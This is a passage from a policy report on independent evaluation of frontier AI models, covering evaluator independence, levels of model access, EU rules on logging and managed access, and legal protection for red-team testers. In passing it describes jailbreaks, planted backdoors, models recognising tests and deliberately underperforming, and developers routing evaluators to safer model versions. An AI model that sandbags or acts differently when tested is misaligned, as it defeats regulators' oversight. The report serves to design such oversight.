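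Because all the plants in the new system received the whole package, the experiment can't show how much each part achieved. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without repeat readings, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still accept a bribe. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business, whatever the repeat readings showed. An AI regulator that copied only the central fund, which is the easiest part, might gain little.

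Two of the other parts, random assignment and repeat testing, are harder to copy for AI. Random assignment needs many qualified evaluators. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms worked on these plants, and a random choice between two biology evaluators would offer much less protection. Repeat tests are less conclusive for AI because a model's score depends partly on how skilfully the tester draws out its abilities, whereas a chimney emits a measurable amount of dust. If a second team gets a higher score, the first may have been careless, dishonest or less skilled. Repeat tests would still catch an evaluator who invented results.

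The plants' response also depended on the regulator. About a tenth of the plants had their water or electricity cut off at least once in the year before the experiment, so plants had reason to avoid a bad report.

### The certifier that missed the wrong silicone

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind. EU law required a *notified body*, a certifier designated by a member state, to check the company's quality system, and PIP appointed the German firm TÜV Rheinland. The French authorities uncovered the fraud in 2010, and a court sentenced PIP's founder to four years in prison in 2013, according to Medical Xpress (2015).

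Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that it used the wrong silicone. CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision* explains that a French court had already accepted a similar argument, finding that purchase records would have shown PIP buying unapproved gel and an amount of approved gel that didn't match its output. An appeal court overturned that ruling in 2015.

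In Schmitt's case, a German appeal court thought regular, announced inspections were enough when nothing looked suspicious, according to Taylor Wessing's *Notified Bodies potentially liable to end users of medical devices rules CJEU*. The Court of Justice of the European Union largely agreed. Its *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise inspections, examine devices or read business records, but did have to act on evidence that a device might break the rules. The Paris Court of Appeal later found TÜV Rheinland partly liable on similar grounds, because some evidence could have led it to do more from September 2006. The firm disputes this finding in its *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal*. Its *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* points out that the French criminal courts treated it as a victim of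 PIP's fraud.

These rulings concerned what TÜV had to inspect and don't establish that its fees made it lenient. PIP is therefore weaker evidence than Gujarat against letting companies pay their auditors. It better supports the conclusion that an honest certifier can miss a fraud if it warns the company before each visit and relies on what the company shows it.

The EU tightened its rules in response. Before the scandal, notified bodies could make surprise visits but didn't do so routinely, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit*. Under the EU's Medical Devices Regulation of 2017, they must inspect a manufacturer without notice at least once every five years and test samples of its products. Manufacturers must also disclose whether another notified body has refused their application, which makes it harder to shop around for a lenient one, although they still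 choose and pay the body that certifies them.

An AI developer could commit a similar fraud by giving evaluators a cautious version of a model and selling a different one. An evaluator with the right access could guard against this by taking a digital fingerprint of the weights it tested and comparing it with one taken, without notice, from the weights on the developer's servers. It could also check the developer's computing records, the nearest equivalent to PIP's invoices, for signs that the model had been trained further after the test.

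The PIP case also shows why an approval should name the people who will do the work. The auditors who inspected PIP's factory worked for TÜV France, which, according to CMS, was not a notified body. If the named team had to do the work and the regulator had to approve any replacement, an accredited evaluator could not pass a difficult test to a less qualified affiliate.

### Too few evaluators

There seems to be no official count of people qualified to test the most capable models, but the same names keep appearing. METR, for example, has worked with both Anthropic and OpenAI. If any contract in the past 12 months disqualified an evaluator, the four evaluators that have agreements with OpenAI could not examine any company's model for the Commission. Article 3 counts unpaid contracts too, so an access agreement alone would be enough. For now, the only workable rule is to weigh an evaluator's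 contracts rather than treat any contract as disqualifying.

Evaluators are in short supply, and they also depend on providers for experience, because they learn by working with unreleased models and usually need the provider's consent to do so. Many of the people who best know a model's weaknesses have worked for the company that built it and may still own shares in it. Excluding everyone with such ties would leave evaluators who are independent but may find few of those weaknesses.

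Some ties should still disqualify an evaluator, such as a current job with the tested company, shares in it, or responsibility for the work under review. For other ties, such as a recent contract, the danger is that an official who urgently needs an evaluator will always judge them acceptable. The Commission could reduce this risk by publishing a short explanation whenever it appoints someone who has had a contract with a provider in the past year. It could also divide the work. For example, a former Halden engineer could suggest where to look for flaws in H5, while people without ties to Halden run the tests and sign the findings.

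The rules for evaluators hired by providers are less developed, and the EU's code has no detailed test of their independence. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) shows the AI Office seeking advice in June on independence and qualifications for these evaluators, and keeps that work separate from the rules for the Commission's own experts. Using the same 12-month declaration for both groups would save evaluators some paperwork and let officials compare their declarations directly.

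Having more evaluators to choose from would help more than improving the form. The Commission could add to their number by reserving a place in each evaluation for a less experienced researcher from a university or public institute, who would get access to an advanced model without first signing a contract with its developer.

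## Setting how much access an evaluator gets

Once the Commission has appointed Ines Marek's firm to run the biological weapons test on Halden's H5, it must decide how much access to the model the firm gets. If Marek had only an ordinary customer account, she would learn little more than which questions the released product refuses. She could learn far more about what the model can do if she had its weights, but then anyone who broke into her office could steal the model.

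### From the interface to the company's files

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts access into types that later writers have mostly kept. *Black-box* access means sending inputs to a model and reading its outputs. *Grey-box* access adds some information from inside the model. *White-box* access covers all of the model's internals and includes the ability to train it further. *Outside-the-box* access covers contextual information, such as source code, training data and the company's own test results.

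In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) rate the risk of several kinds of theft and misuse as low, medium or high for each kind of access. They describe the ratings as indicative. They wrote the report for RUSI, a British defence research institute, after workshops with evaluators, AI companies and security experts. Google supported the project.

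Queries through an interface can prove that a model does something harmful, because one dangerous answer is enough, but they are much worse at proving that it never does. Marek can try only a tiny share of the possible questions, and when she gets a refusal from H5, she can't tell whether it came from the model or from a separate filter that blocked her question first. Even this shallow access carries risks. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of jailbreaks as high, and a trick that works for Marek may also work for criminals. They rate the risk of theft as medium, because someone who collects enough answers can train a copy of the model on them.

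Companies often keep a *helpful-only* version of a model, which they have not trained to refuse harmful requests, and they can also switch off the filters around it. By testing this version, Marek could learn what H5 could do for someone who had defeated its safeguards. She could then repeat the test on the normal version and compare the results to see how much the safeguards achieve. But she would also have a tool that helps with almost anything. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a malicious evaluator who uses such a version for a cyberattack. Even an honest evaluator's notes would be dangerous if H5 turned out to be good at biology.

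Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. These *reasoning traces*, also called chains of thought, help an evaluator tell whether a model can't do a task or is refusing to. They can also show that the model recognised it was being tested. However, the written reasoning can differ from whatever actually produced the answer. Companies often hide the raw traces, which rivals could use to train their own models.

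*Fine-tuning* means training the model a little further on examples the evaluator chooses. It can bring out abilities that safety training has hidden, and it shows what a customer or thief could do with the same tools. Marek would have to choose her examples carefully, because if she trained H5 on papers about dangerous viruses, she might measure what she had taught it. Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model the riskiest kind of access, since a dishonest tester could remove safeguards or plant a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour. Halden could protect its customers by giving Marek a separate copy on its own servers and deleting it afterwards.

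Access to a model's *internals* means observing, and perhaps changing, the calculations inside it as it runs. An evaluator can use this access to search automatically for inputs that defeat the safeguards, or to look for signs that the model is deliberately underperforming. Losing control of the weights is the most serious risk, because anyone who copies them can keep the model permanently. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network.

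But evaluators rarely need the weights file itself. Casper and colleagues describe *de facto white-box* access, in which the evaluator can run any analysis on the company's servers but can't copy the weights. In their comparison, it allows every test of the model that full white-box access allows, which makes it a good upper limit on access for most evaluations of closed models. Some risk remains. Charnock and colleagues report that researchers have worked out details of a model's size and design from its *log-probabilities*, which record how likely each possible next word was.

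Source code reveals little about what a model has learned, because that is stored in the weights. But it is good evidence of how the company runs the model, for instance whether the safety filter checks every request or skips some customers. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) points out that outside auditors already get access to source code when they audit the largest online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act. Google, lobbying on the draft AI Act in 2021, claimed that there would "always be better methods" for verifying an AI system's performance. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. Google's claim seems roughly right for performance, but many safety questions are about what the company does with the model. However, access would expose the company's techniques to rivals and the code's weak points to hackers.

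The hosting infrastructure is the set of servers and networks that run the model. An evaluator who can inspect it can check which version customers are using and how well the company guards the weights. But login details for these systems are valuable to hackers. Hurel and colleagues also warn that infrastructure access is the hardest kind to detect and revoke.

Company records, such as internal test results and incident reports, show what a company knew and which results it left out. They also help an evaluator decide what to test. METR used such material to review Anthropic's argument about automated research. A company can instead offer only an assurance about its records. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, but an evaluator who hasn't seen the results can't check the claim. However, records of training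 methods could help a rival build a similar model, and records of known weaknesses would help an attacker.

### Whether an interface is enough

Casper and colleagues argue that access through an interface alone is insufficient for a rigorous audit. The tester has to guess which inputs matter, and is unlikely to guess the trigger for a backdoor. The tester also can't examine the filters separately from the model. A developer that knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

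The objection about filters matters less now, because a company can let an evaluator switch them off without revealing the model's internals. Evaluators still have to guess, although a helpful-only version of the model makes their guesses more productive.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) takes the opposing view, treating black-box access as the minimum for every auditor and adding more only where the audit needs it. Evidence from outputs is easy to attribute because the system plainly did what the auditor recorded, whereas patterns in its internals are open to interpretation. The same black-box test also works on different models and stays valid when a company changes its training methods. Cen and Alur accept that such tests can't establish a developer's intentions or whether it followed best practice, but they think full access to the training process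 is often unnecessary.

The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they are about different kinds of audit. Cen and Alur use a New York City law on bias in hiring software as their case study. An auditor can show bias by comparing the software's scores for men and women, without knowing why the scores differ. The worry for H5 is a rare, catastrophic answer, and a few thousand harmless answers are weak evidence that one will never occur.

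Cen and Alur also suggest treating an audit as a statistical test whose starting assumption works like a legal presumption, so whoever wants to overturn it has to supply the evidence. If the law presumes H5 safe, Marek must find a dangerous answer, and an interface may be all she needs. If the law presumes H5 dangerous, Halden has to show that it is safe, which gives Halden a good reason to offer deeper access, because harmless answers alone won't be convincing.

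Later evidence mostly supports deeper access. Charnock and colleagues cite 2025 experiments on models with public weights, in which attacks on the internals uncovered dangerous capabilities that question-and-answer testing had missed. Casper is one of the paper's five authors, so the paper is not an independent check on his earlier argument. The paper also reports that, as of January 2026, no external evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model. OpenAI's November agreements with four evaluators may begin to change that, though the reported terms don't mention weights. It is still unclear how much more an evaluator would find by examining the internals of the most capable closed models.

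### Three levels and the EU code's wording

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each of which covers the model, information about it and the time allowed.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries, versions from different stages of training, helpful-only version, reasoning traces, filters on or off | Adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities, sampling controls and the filters' responses | Adds full internals, fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator defines, and direct access to the filters |
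| Information | System prompt (the model's standing instructions), topics in the training data, details of safeguards, assurances about internal tests | Adds tool settings and detailed internal test methods | Adds dataset contents, full internal reports and filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |
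| Standard in the EU code | "Best practice" | "State of the art" | "More innovative" |

They recommend that companies, evaluators and policymakers choose a level for each kind of access separately, since a company might reasonably offer deep access to the model and little information about its training. One kind of access can't always replace another. For example, an evaluator with the entire training dataset could still miss a backdoor that would be easier to find from the model's internals. They also argue that developers could offer AL2 now without much security risk. Developers were some way short of that level in 2025, when the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week of access.

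The labels are not yet stable enough for a legal text. Charnock and colleagues put raw reasoning traces in AL1, but Hurel and colleagues, who adopted the same three levels four months later, put them in AL2. A rule that required "AL1 access" would let a company use the later definition to withhold the traces, so the drafter should list each item by name.

The EU code lists types of access for evaluators but leaves it unclear when a company must provide them. In Appendix 3.4, Samwald and colleagues require "adequate access" for evaluation teams, including, "as appropriate", internal calculations, raw output scores, reasoning traces and the model version with the fewest safeguards. Appendix 3.5 extends the requirement to external evaluators, subject to background checks on anyone who might get access to unreleased weights. A company must also describe in its Model Report the access it gave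 its internal and external evaluators, unless the external evaluators report this to the AI Office themselves. The AI Office can then see whether the external evaluators got less access.

Charnock and colleagues consider AL1 the minimum that the code requires, which seems too generous to companies. Under the code, evaluators should also draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the people who might misuse it, and fine-tuning is listed as one way to do so. If a criminal group could fine-tune H5, an evaluator who couldn't would run a weaker test than the code requires. AL2 therefore seems a better reading of the minimum for weapons and hacking.

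The code's access requirements are firmer for testing after release. Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its reasoning traces and the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe to an earlier one. The words "as appropriate" do not qualify this list. An evaluator therefore has a clearer claim to the helpful-only version of H5 after release than before, when a bad result could still stop the release. The drafters should apply the Measure 3.5 list to testing before release as well.

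### What the Commission can demand

Halden can argue with an evaluator it has hired about what is "adequate", but it has less room to argue with the Commission. Article 92(3), in the European Commission's consolidated text of the AI Act, lets the Commission request access to a model through APIs, the interfaces that software uses to query it, "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal testing and safeguards. Officials would be wise to hold one, because they need to know that a helpful-only version exists before they can ask for it.

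Article 2 of the European Commission's Regulation 2026/1755 has a much longer list, which covers internal access, source code, model weights, the hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and modify the state of the system while using the model. The access may include everything the provider's employees have, and more. The provider must also make sure that no technical or other constraint "materially" impedes an appropriate evaluation.

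Comparing evaluators with employees lets officials ask for whatever Halden's own biology testers use, without having to know the name of every internal tool. But permissions vary widely among employees, and an engineer who can alter the weights has far more access than Marek needs. The decision should therefore name the team or role used for the comparison.

The main limit is that the access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". If the Commission wants to know whether H5 can design a pathogen, it would struggle to justify asking for a copy of the software that handles Halden's customer accounts. A provider might also object that the Act mentions source code but not weights, and that such an intrusive power should be stated in the Act itself. The Commission probably has the better argument, since the Act's wording is broad and running a test on the weights is an obvious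 "technical means". Its case would be stronger if it asked to use the weights on Halden's servers rather than take a copy.

### How many runs, and how fast

Under Article 2, the Commission's decision may also set minimum technical requirements for performance, *latency* (the delay before a response) and *throughput* (how much work the system handles in a given time). Like rate limits, these can determine whether a test finishes in time to be useful.

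Suppose H5 gives dangerous help in a fraction *p* of attempts at a certain task. If the runs are independent, the chance that Marek sees no failure in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* clean runs, she can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would make this chance less than 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for *p* gives an upper limit of about 3/*n*. After 100 clean runs, she can exclude only failure rates above about 3%, and a 3% rate would mean 30,000 dangerous answers in a million attempts. To exclude rates above 0.1%, she needs about 3,000 clean runs. If one run fails, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, and she needs about 4,700 runs to exclude the same rates.

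If each run is a long task that takes two hours, 3,000 runs take 6,000 hours of model time. With 50 runs in parallel, Marek finishes in five days. With five in parallel, she needs 50 days, well beyond the 30 days that the US government gets under the June order. With nine, she could just finish within 30 days, but only if she started on the first morning and nothing went wrong. To finish the runs in ten days and leave the rest for preparation and analysis, she would need 25 in parallel. The access decision should state how many parallel runs the evaluator gets. The EU code by Samwald and colleagues is less precise, but it does require enough computing power for long runs, parallel runs and repeats.

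The code also lists limits on output as a way to stop people extracting weights through an interface. These limits are mostly compatible with high throughput because test transcripts are small. If each run produced half a megabyte of text, 3,000 runs would produce 1.5 gigabytes. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. Halden could cap the data leaving its servers at 5 gigabytes, which would let Marek finish her test but stop anyone from copying even 1% of the weights.

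The 3,000 runs show only how often H5 fails on the kinds of prompts Marek chose, whereas an attacker will search for the prompts that work best. The results also apply to real use only if H5 behaves the same way there as it does in tests. Deeper access helps with some of these problems. For example, Marek could use log-probabilities to find that a dangerous reply has a one in 10,000 chance of appearing, without waiting for it to appear. This works better for short answers than for a two-hour task, in which thousands of small choices affect the outcome.

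### Switching off the provider's logs

Under Article 2(3) of the European Commission's regulation, the Commission may require a provider to disable any logging that could track or record the Commission's access to the model, but only as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation.

There are good reasons for this power. If Halden could read Marek's questions, it could train its models to pass them. It could also work out what the Commission suspects and prepare its defence before the evaluation finished. The EU code's ban on storing or analysing external tests doesn't solve this, because Marek couldn't easily check whether Halden had obeyed it.

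The logs also protect the provider. Hurel and colleagues recommend session logging as a defence against model theft, and Charnock and colleagues suggest audit trails that record who connected to a server and what they did there. Suppose a copy of H5 appeared online a month after the evaluation. Without logs, neither Halden nor Marek could show whether the leak came from Marek's team. Nor could they show whether one of her staff had used the helpful-only version to get instructions for making a toxin. Switching off logs could also keep security staff from noticing intruders at a time when outsiders have unusually deep access. The risk is greatest in tests for weapons skills, which need the most secrecy because their questions are sensitive, and which also use a dangerous version of the model.

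Disabling logs also doesn't fully protect the test, because Halden could still recognise the Commission's account as questions arrive and send them to a more cautious version of H5. Sending some questions from ordinary customer accounts that Halden can't link to the Commission would help check for this.

The power is useful, but the Commission should apply it only to the content of a test, not to the rest of the record. Halden could keep a log of who connected, when, and how much data left its servers, but not of the questions or answers. A separate system could record the full sessions in encrypted form, with the Commission holding one key and an independent custodian another. They would open the record only if there were evidence of theft or misuse, and delete it after a fixed period. The limit to what is "necessary" supports this kind of arrangement, but Article 2 doesn't require the Commission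 to keep any log in place of the provider's. The Commission can commit to keeping one in each access decision, which must already set the conditions of access. Even a complete log only helps after the event, so it can't replace isolating the test from live networks.

### Seeing enough without seeing everything

Arms inspectors have long had to verify what happens inside sites whose owners have legitimate secrets. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, a country that suspects another of cheating can request a *challenge inspection*, which the inspected country has no right to refuse. But that country can limit what inspectors see through *managed access*. It may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit the analysis of samples to whether they contain chemicals on the treaty's lists, so that inspectors don't learn the recipe for a commercial product.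 It may also ask the inspectors to pick a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion another way.

The International Atomic Energy Agency works under a similar rule. Its Additional Protocol, a 1997 model agreement that gives inspectors wider access, lets a country arrange managed access to protect commercial secrets or information that could help others build weapons. These arrangements must still let the agency do the work needed to give credible assurance that the site has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

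Both systems protect secrets while allowing the inquiry to continue, and an AI regulator could copy this approach. Halden could refuse to hand over the weights as long as it let Marek run her analyses on its servers. If it would not show her the whole training dataset, she could choose a random sample of files, or submit searches and receive only the number of matches. Whenever Halden withheld something, it would have to offer another way to answer the same question. Article 2 does not require such substitutes, though the Commission could require them in its decisions.

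The comparison has limits. A sample either contains a listed nerve agent or doesn't, but a model's score depends on the skill of the tester, who may need to explore before she knows what to ask for. An inspector can see a machine under a sheet and ask about it, whereas Marek might never find out that Halden had left a version of H5 off its list. The chemical weapons model is also less tested than its reputation suggests. No country is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection, and experience of managed access under that procedure comes mainly from practice exercises.

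*Secure enclaves*, sealed parts of a computer whose contents even its owner can't read, may eventually let Marek run private tests on weights she never sees. Charnock and colleagues warn that such tools must become more efficient and easier to operate before anyone can rely on them at scale. For now, a managed-access order for H5 could give Marek the helpful-only version, its reasoning traces, fine-tuning on a separate copy and 25 parallel sessions for 20 business days, all on Halden's servers. If she found signs that the model was deliberately underperforming, the order could let her examine its internals without a new decision and without the weights leaving the building.

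## Protecting authorised testers from criminal and civil liability

The access order for H5 would let Ines Marek's team work on Halden's servers, but it would not protect them from prosecution or a lawsuit over what they did there. A test can produce material that is illegal to create, prosecutors can treat the test as hacking, and the provider can sue the tester or close her account. Britain has addressed the creation of illegal material through the *technology testing defence* in the Crime and Policing Act 2026. Protection from hacking charges and lawsuits still depends mostly on promises by prosecutors and companies.

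### When the test is itself an offence

In Britain it is an offence to make an indecent *pseudo-photograph* of a child, which means an image that appears to be a photograph, whether made by computer or otherwise. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison. A tester could be prosecuted even if the model's safeguards block the image, because a prosecutor could argue that the tester attempted to make it.

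In *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025), the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that finds abuse images online and works to remove them, describes the danger as creating criminal images "inadvertently". Careful testers are probably in a worse position than careless ones. The Court of Appeal held in 2002 that making an image requires a deliberate act by someone who knows that the result is, or is likely to be, indecent. Someone who produces an image by accident while testing something else might therefore avoid liability, but a tester who sets out to check the safeguards knows what a failure would produce.

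The legal risk also stops developers from checking their own fixes, according to the UK Government's memorandum on the new power. Meanwhile, the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* reports that the IWF identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, a rise of 26,385%, which implies about 13 in 2024. Better detection may explain some of the rise, but hardly all of it.

Sections 72 to 74 of the Act add an offence, with a maximum sentence of five years, of making, possessing or supplying an *image-generator*, meaning a program or anything else made or adapted for creating child abuse images. A tester who obtained an offender's model to find out what it could do would commit this offence by possessing it. The factsheet says the offence won't criminalise AI developers, and the wording supports this, because general-purpose image models aren't made for that use. The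 sections were still not in force in August 2026.

### From the Act to a named tester

The testing defence has three layers, and a tester has no protection until all of them are in place:

- Section 111 of the Act lets the Secretary of State create defences for authorised testers, and section 112 lists the offences that these defences can cover.
- Regulations create the defence itself. Under section 252 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, both Houses of Parliament must approve a draft first.
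- The Secretary of State authorises particular testers, and Parliament has no vote on these decisions.

Sections 111 and 112 have been in force since 29 June 2026, but ministers do not appear to have made any regulations by early August 2026. Without regulations there is no defence and no authorised tester, so a charity that tested an image model would face the same legal risk as before the Act.

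The Act sets no deadline for the regulations. By contrast, it requires ministers to report to Parliament by 31 December 2026 on their progress with a separate power to extend online safety law to AI services. A similar duty would have suited the testing defence, since testers cannot use it until the regulations exist.

An earlier version of the bill covered less but gave Parliament more control. It would have allowed tests only of child abuse image-generators, and only by the minister or a person named in the regulations. Adding a tester would therefore have meant amending the regulations. The government replaced that version in November 2025. Hanson (2025), the Home Office minister, said in *Crime and Policing Bill* that the new clauses also cover extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. Ministers will be able to add a tester without returning to Parliament. The UK government's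 *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* mentions AI developers and charities such as the IWF as candidates. The memorandum adds officials in government departments, which could include AISI.

The regulations may contain:

- conditions for testers, either written into the regulations or set by the minister for each authorisation
- rules for changing, suspending or withdrawing an authorisation
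- ways to enforce the conditions, including a new criminal offence punishable with a fine
- fees that recover the government's costs.

The government argues for leaving this to regulations because AI changes quickly and the safety requirements need detailed work. It wants the option of creating an offence because the material is so sensitive. It sees no need for Parliament to approve each authorisation, which the memorandum calls "essentially a contractual or regulatory process". That description understates the decision, which allows an organisation to do something that anyone else could be imprisoned for. Parliament need not vote on every tester, but the minister should publish a list of the authorised organisations.

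The government outlined the conditions while the bill was before Parliament. In the Lords debate recorded by Parallel Parliament, Lord Hanson promised "rigorous oversight and strict mandatory operational safeguards". PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) describes a planned group that would protect sensitive data, prevent leaks and support researchers distressed by the work. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports warnings that realistic AI images make it hard to tell whether abuse material is real. A leaked test image could therefore lead police to search for a child who does not exist.

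### What the regulations need to settle

The most important choice is which breaches of the conditions should cost a tester the defence. The regulations should remove it when someone acts outside the authorised purpose, and punish procedural lapses with a fine or suspension. If every breach removed the defence, a tester who filed a log a day late could in theory face ten years in prison, but if none did, someone could keep images for private use and risk only a fine.

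They should also make clear whom an authorisation covers. Since June 2026, section 250 has made an organisation guilty of any offence that one of its senior managers commits while acting within their authority. A prosecutor might therefore charge a charity if the minister had authorised the head of its testing team but not the charity itself. If the minister had authorised only the charity, its staff might be unsure whether they had a defence. An authorisation should name the organisation and specify which staff it protects.

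The list of offences in section 112 omits sections 106 and 107 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. These make it an offence to possess or publish certain pornographic images showing sex between relatives, or sexual activity involving someone who is, or is pretending to be, under 16. Both offences depend on what a reasonable person would think the image shows, so a realistic AI image could qualify. The risk is small for now, because the offences were not in force in August and a prosecution needs the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions. But the minister should use the power to update the list to add them before they take effect.

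A defence helps only once someone is under suspicion. Police who found test images on a laptop could still arrest its owner and seize the charity's computers while they checked whether the testing was authorised. A confidential register that police could consult at any hour would prevent most of these arrests and seizures. An authorisation also does not bind foreign prosecutors, so a British tester who uses a model on American servers would need separate advice on American law.

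### Fixed defences for Ofcom and the intelligence services

The Act itself gives defences to the image-generator offence to the intelligence services and Ofcom, the online safety regulator. Ofcom's defence covers its staff, its contractors and anyone who "assisted" it in its online safety work. These people need no authorisation, and a minister can't suspend their protection, but they must prove in court that they acted for the purposes of their official functions.

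A fixed defence is reasonable for a public body whose functions are set out in law. It would be dangerous for a category such as "AI developers", because an offender who trained a model on abuse images could claim to be one. Authorising testers by name avoids this, but each tester then depends on a minister's decision.

There is also a fixed defence for anyone who acts to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A charity that studied an offender's model could plausibly rely on it. A company testing its own new product could argue that it was preventing future crimes, but it would have to prove this after prosecutors had charged it, and few company lawyers would recommend taking that risk.

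### The demand for compulsory testing

Lord Hanson told peers that the defence could help a company find weaknesses in its models and remove them. But the Act doesn't require companies to look for them. When the government announced the plan, the NSPCC, a children's charity, welcomed it and called for testing to be mandatory for developers.

Parliamentarians pressed the point in written questions in January 2026. One asked for an assessment of the merits of mandatory testing. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that "no option is off the table" and pointed to the new defence and the new image-generator offence, but did not give that assessment.

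A duty to test would be worthwhile, because the companies least likely to volunteer are probably those with the weakest safeguards. It would have to come after the regulations, or Parliament would be ordering companies to risk committing an offence. A minister can currently refuse an authorisation for any good reason, but under a duty to test, a company that could not get authorised would have no lawful option.

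The better duty would require developers to submit their image models to an authorised tester, without having to run the tests themselves. Far fewer people would then need permission to create illegal images, and the results would come from outside the company. But a handful of testers might not keep up with new releases, so large developers with good security should also be able to apply for authorisation.

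### Lawsuits and closed accounts

Section 111 covers only criminal offences. A provider could still sue an authorised tester for breaking its terms of use, or close the tester's account, which is much cheaper and stops the research at once.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) proposed that AI companies make two promises. Under a *legal safe harbour*, a company would not sue researchers who tested its models in good faith and followed its rules for disclosing flaws. Under a *technical safe harbour*, it would not suspend those researchers' accounts. Since companies can't easily distinguish a researcher from a criminal, universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for applicants, and anyone who lost an account could appeal. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

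Some companies already promised to protect people who looked for ordinary security flaws, but these promises often excluded research on what a model says. Some also let the company alone decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which leaves the researcher with almost no protection after an embarrassing discovery, when they most need it. OpenAI widened its safe harbour to include research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the proposal, though the exact scope remained unclear.

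HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting security flaws, has since taken up the idea and published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised and not to sue the researchers, but it doesn't protect researchers from legal action by anyone else.

The EU's code of practice goes further in that its signatories make the promise to a regulator as well as to researchers. Under Measure 3.5 of the safety chapter by Samwald and colleagues, a company may not take "legal or technical retaliation" against outside evaluators for testing its released models or publishing the results. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can't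 normally delay publication by more than 30 business days.

Suppose Marek tests H5 after its release, finds that it gives dangerous help with a virus, and tells Halden on 1 June. Halden can ask her to delay publication for about six weeks while it repairs the model, or longer if publishing would materially increase the risk. It must not close her account in the meantime. If it does, her obvious remedy is a complaint to the AI Office, because she did not sign the code and so may be unable to enforce it in court.

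The protection covers evaluators whom a company has given access under Measure 3.5, so it may not help a researcher who has an ordinary account and whom Halden never selected. It also applies only after release. Before release, Marek has only the protection she can negotiate, and Halden has the stronger position because it can choose someone else. Extending the same wording to tests before release would place little burden on honest companies, as long as they could protect trade secrets and keep the findings confidential until release.

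### Copyright and hacking law in the United States

American researchers have also worried about section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which forbids bypassing a digital lock on a copyrighted work. Because software is copyrighted, a company might argue that someone who got round a model's safeguards had broken this law. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the US Copyright Office. Researchers requested an exemption for testing AI systems for bias and other harmful outputs, and the computer crime section of the Department of Justice supported them.

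In October 2024 the Copyright Office recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian refused it. The Office accepted that the research was valuable but found that researchers' difficulties came mostly from companies' control over accounts and terms of use, not from section 1201, so a copyright exemption would not remove them. This suggests that much AI testing involves no digital lock at all, which is mildly reassuring, but it gives no firm protection to a researcher whom a company sues. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027, and a new application would be stronger if it included examples of companies that had threatened researchers under section 1201.

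Hacking law is a greater concern for anyone who tests a company's systems as well as its model. Under a Department of Justice policy in force since May 2022, federal prosecutors should not charge people under the computer crime statute, 18 U.S.C. 1030, for good-faith security research. To qualify, the researcher must be testing for a security flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to improve security or safety. Someone who finds a flaw and demands money to keep quiet does not qualify.

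The policy protects anyone whose conduct fits, without an application. An amateur who notices a flaw by chance would therefore find it much more useful than the British defence. But it is only an instruction to prosecutors, and the department can withdraw it at any time. It doesn't stop a state from prosecuting or a company from suing, and the federal statute lets companies sue for some losses. It is also unclear whether a harmful answer from an AI system counts as a "security flaw". The department's support for the copyright exemption suggests that it would not want to prosecute such research, but a later attorney general could disagree. The June 2026 executive order's priority on AI-assisted hacking gives researchers another reason to get written permission.

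### Britain's Computer Misuse Act

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has no public interest defence. A researcher who accesses a computer without its owner's consent can commit an offence even if their only aim is to warn the owner. Most AI tests avoid this problem because the provider has consented or the tester runs the model on their own machines. The legal risk arises when a test involves someone else's system, or when the provider later disputes what it agreed to.

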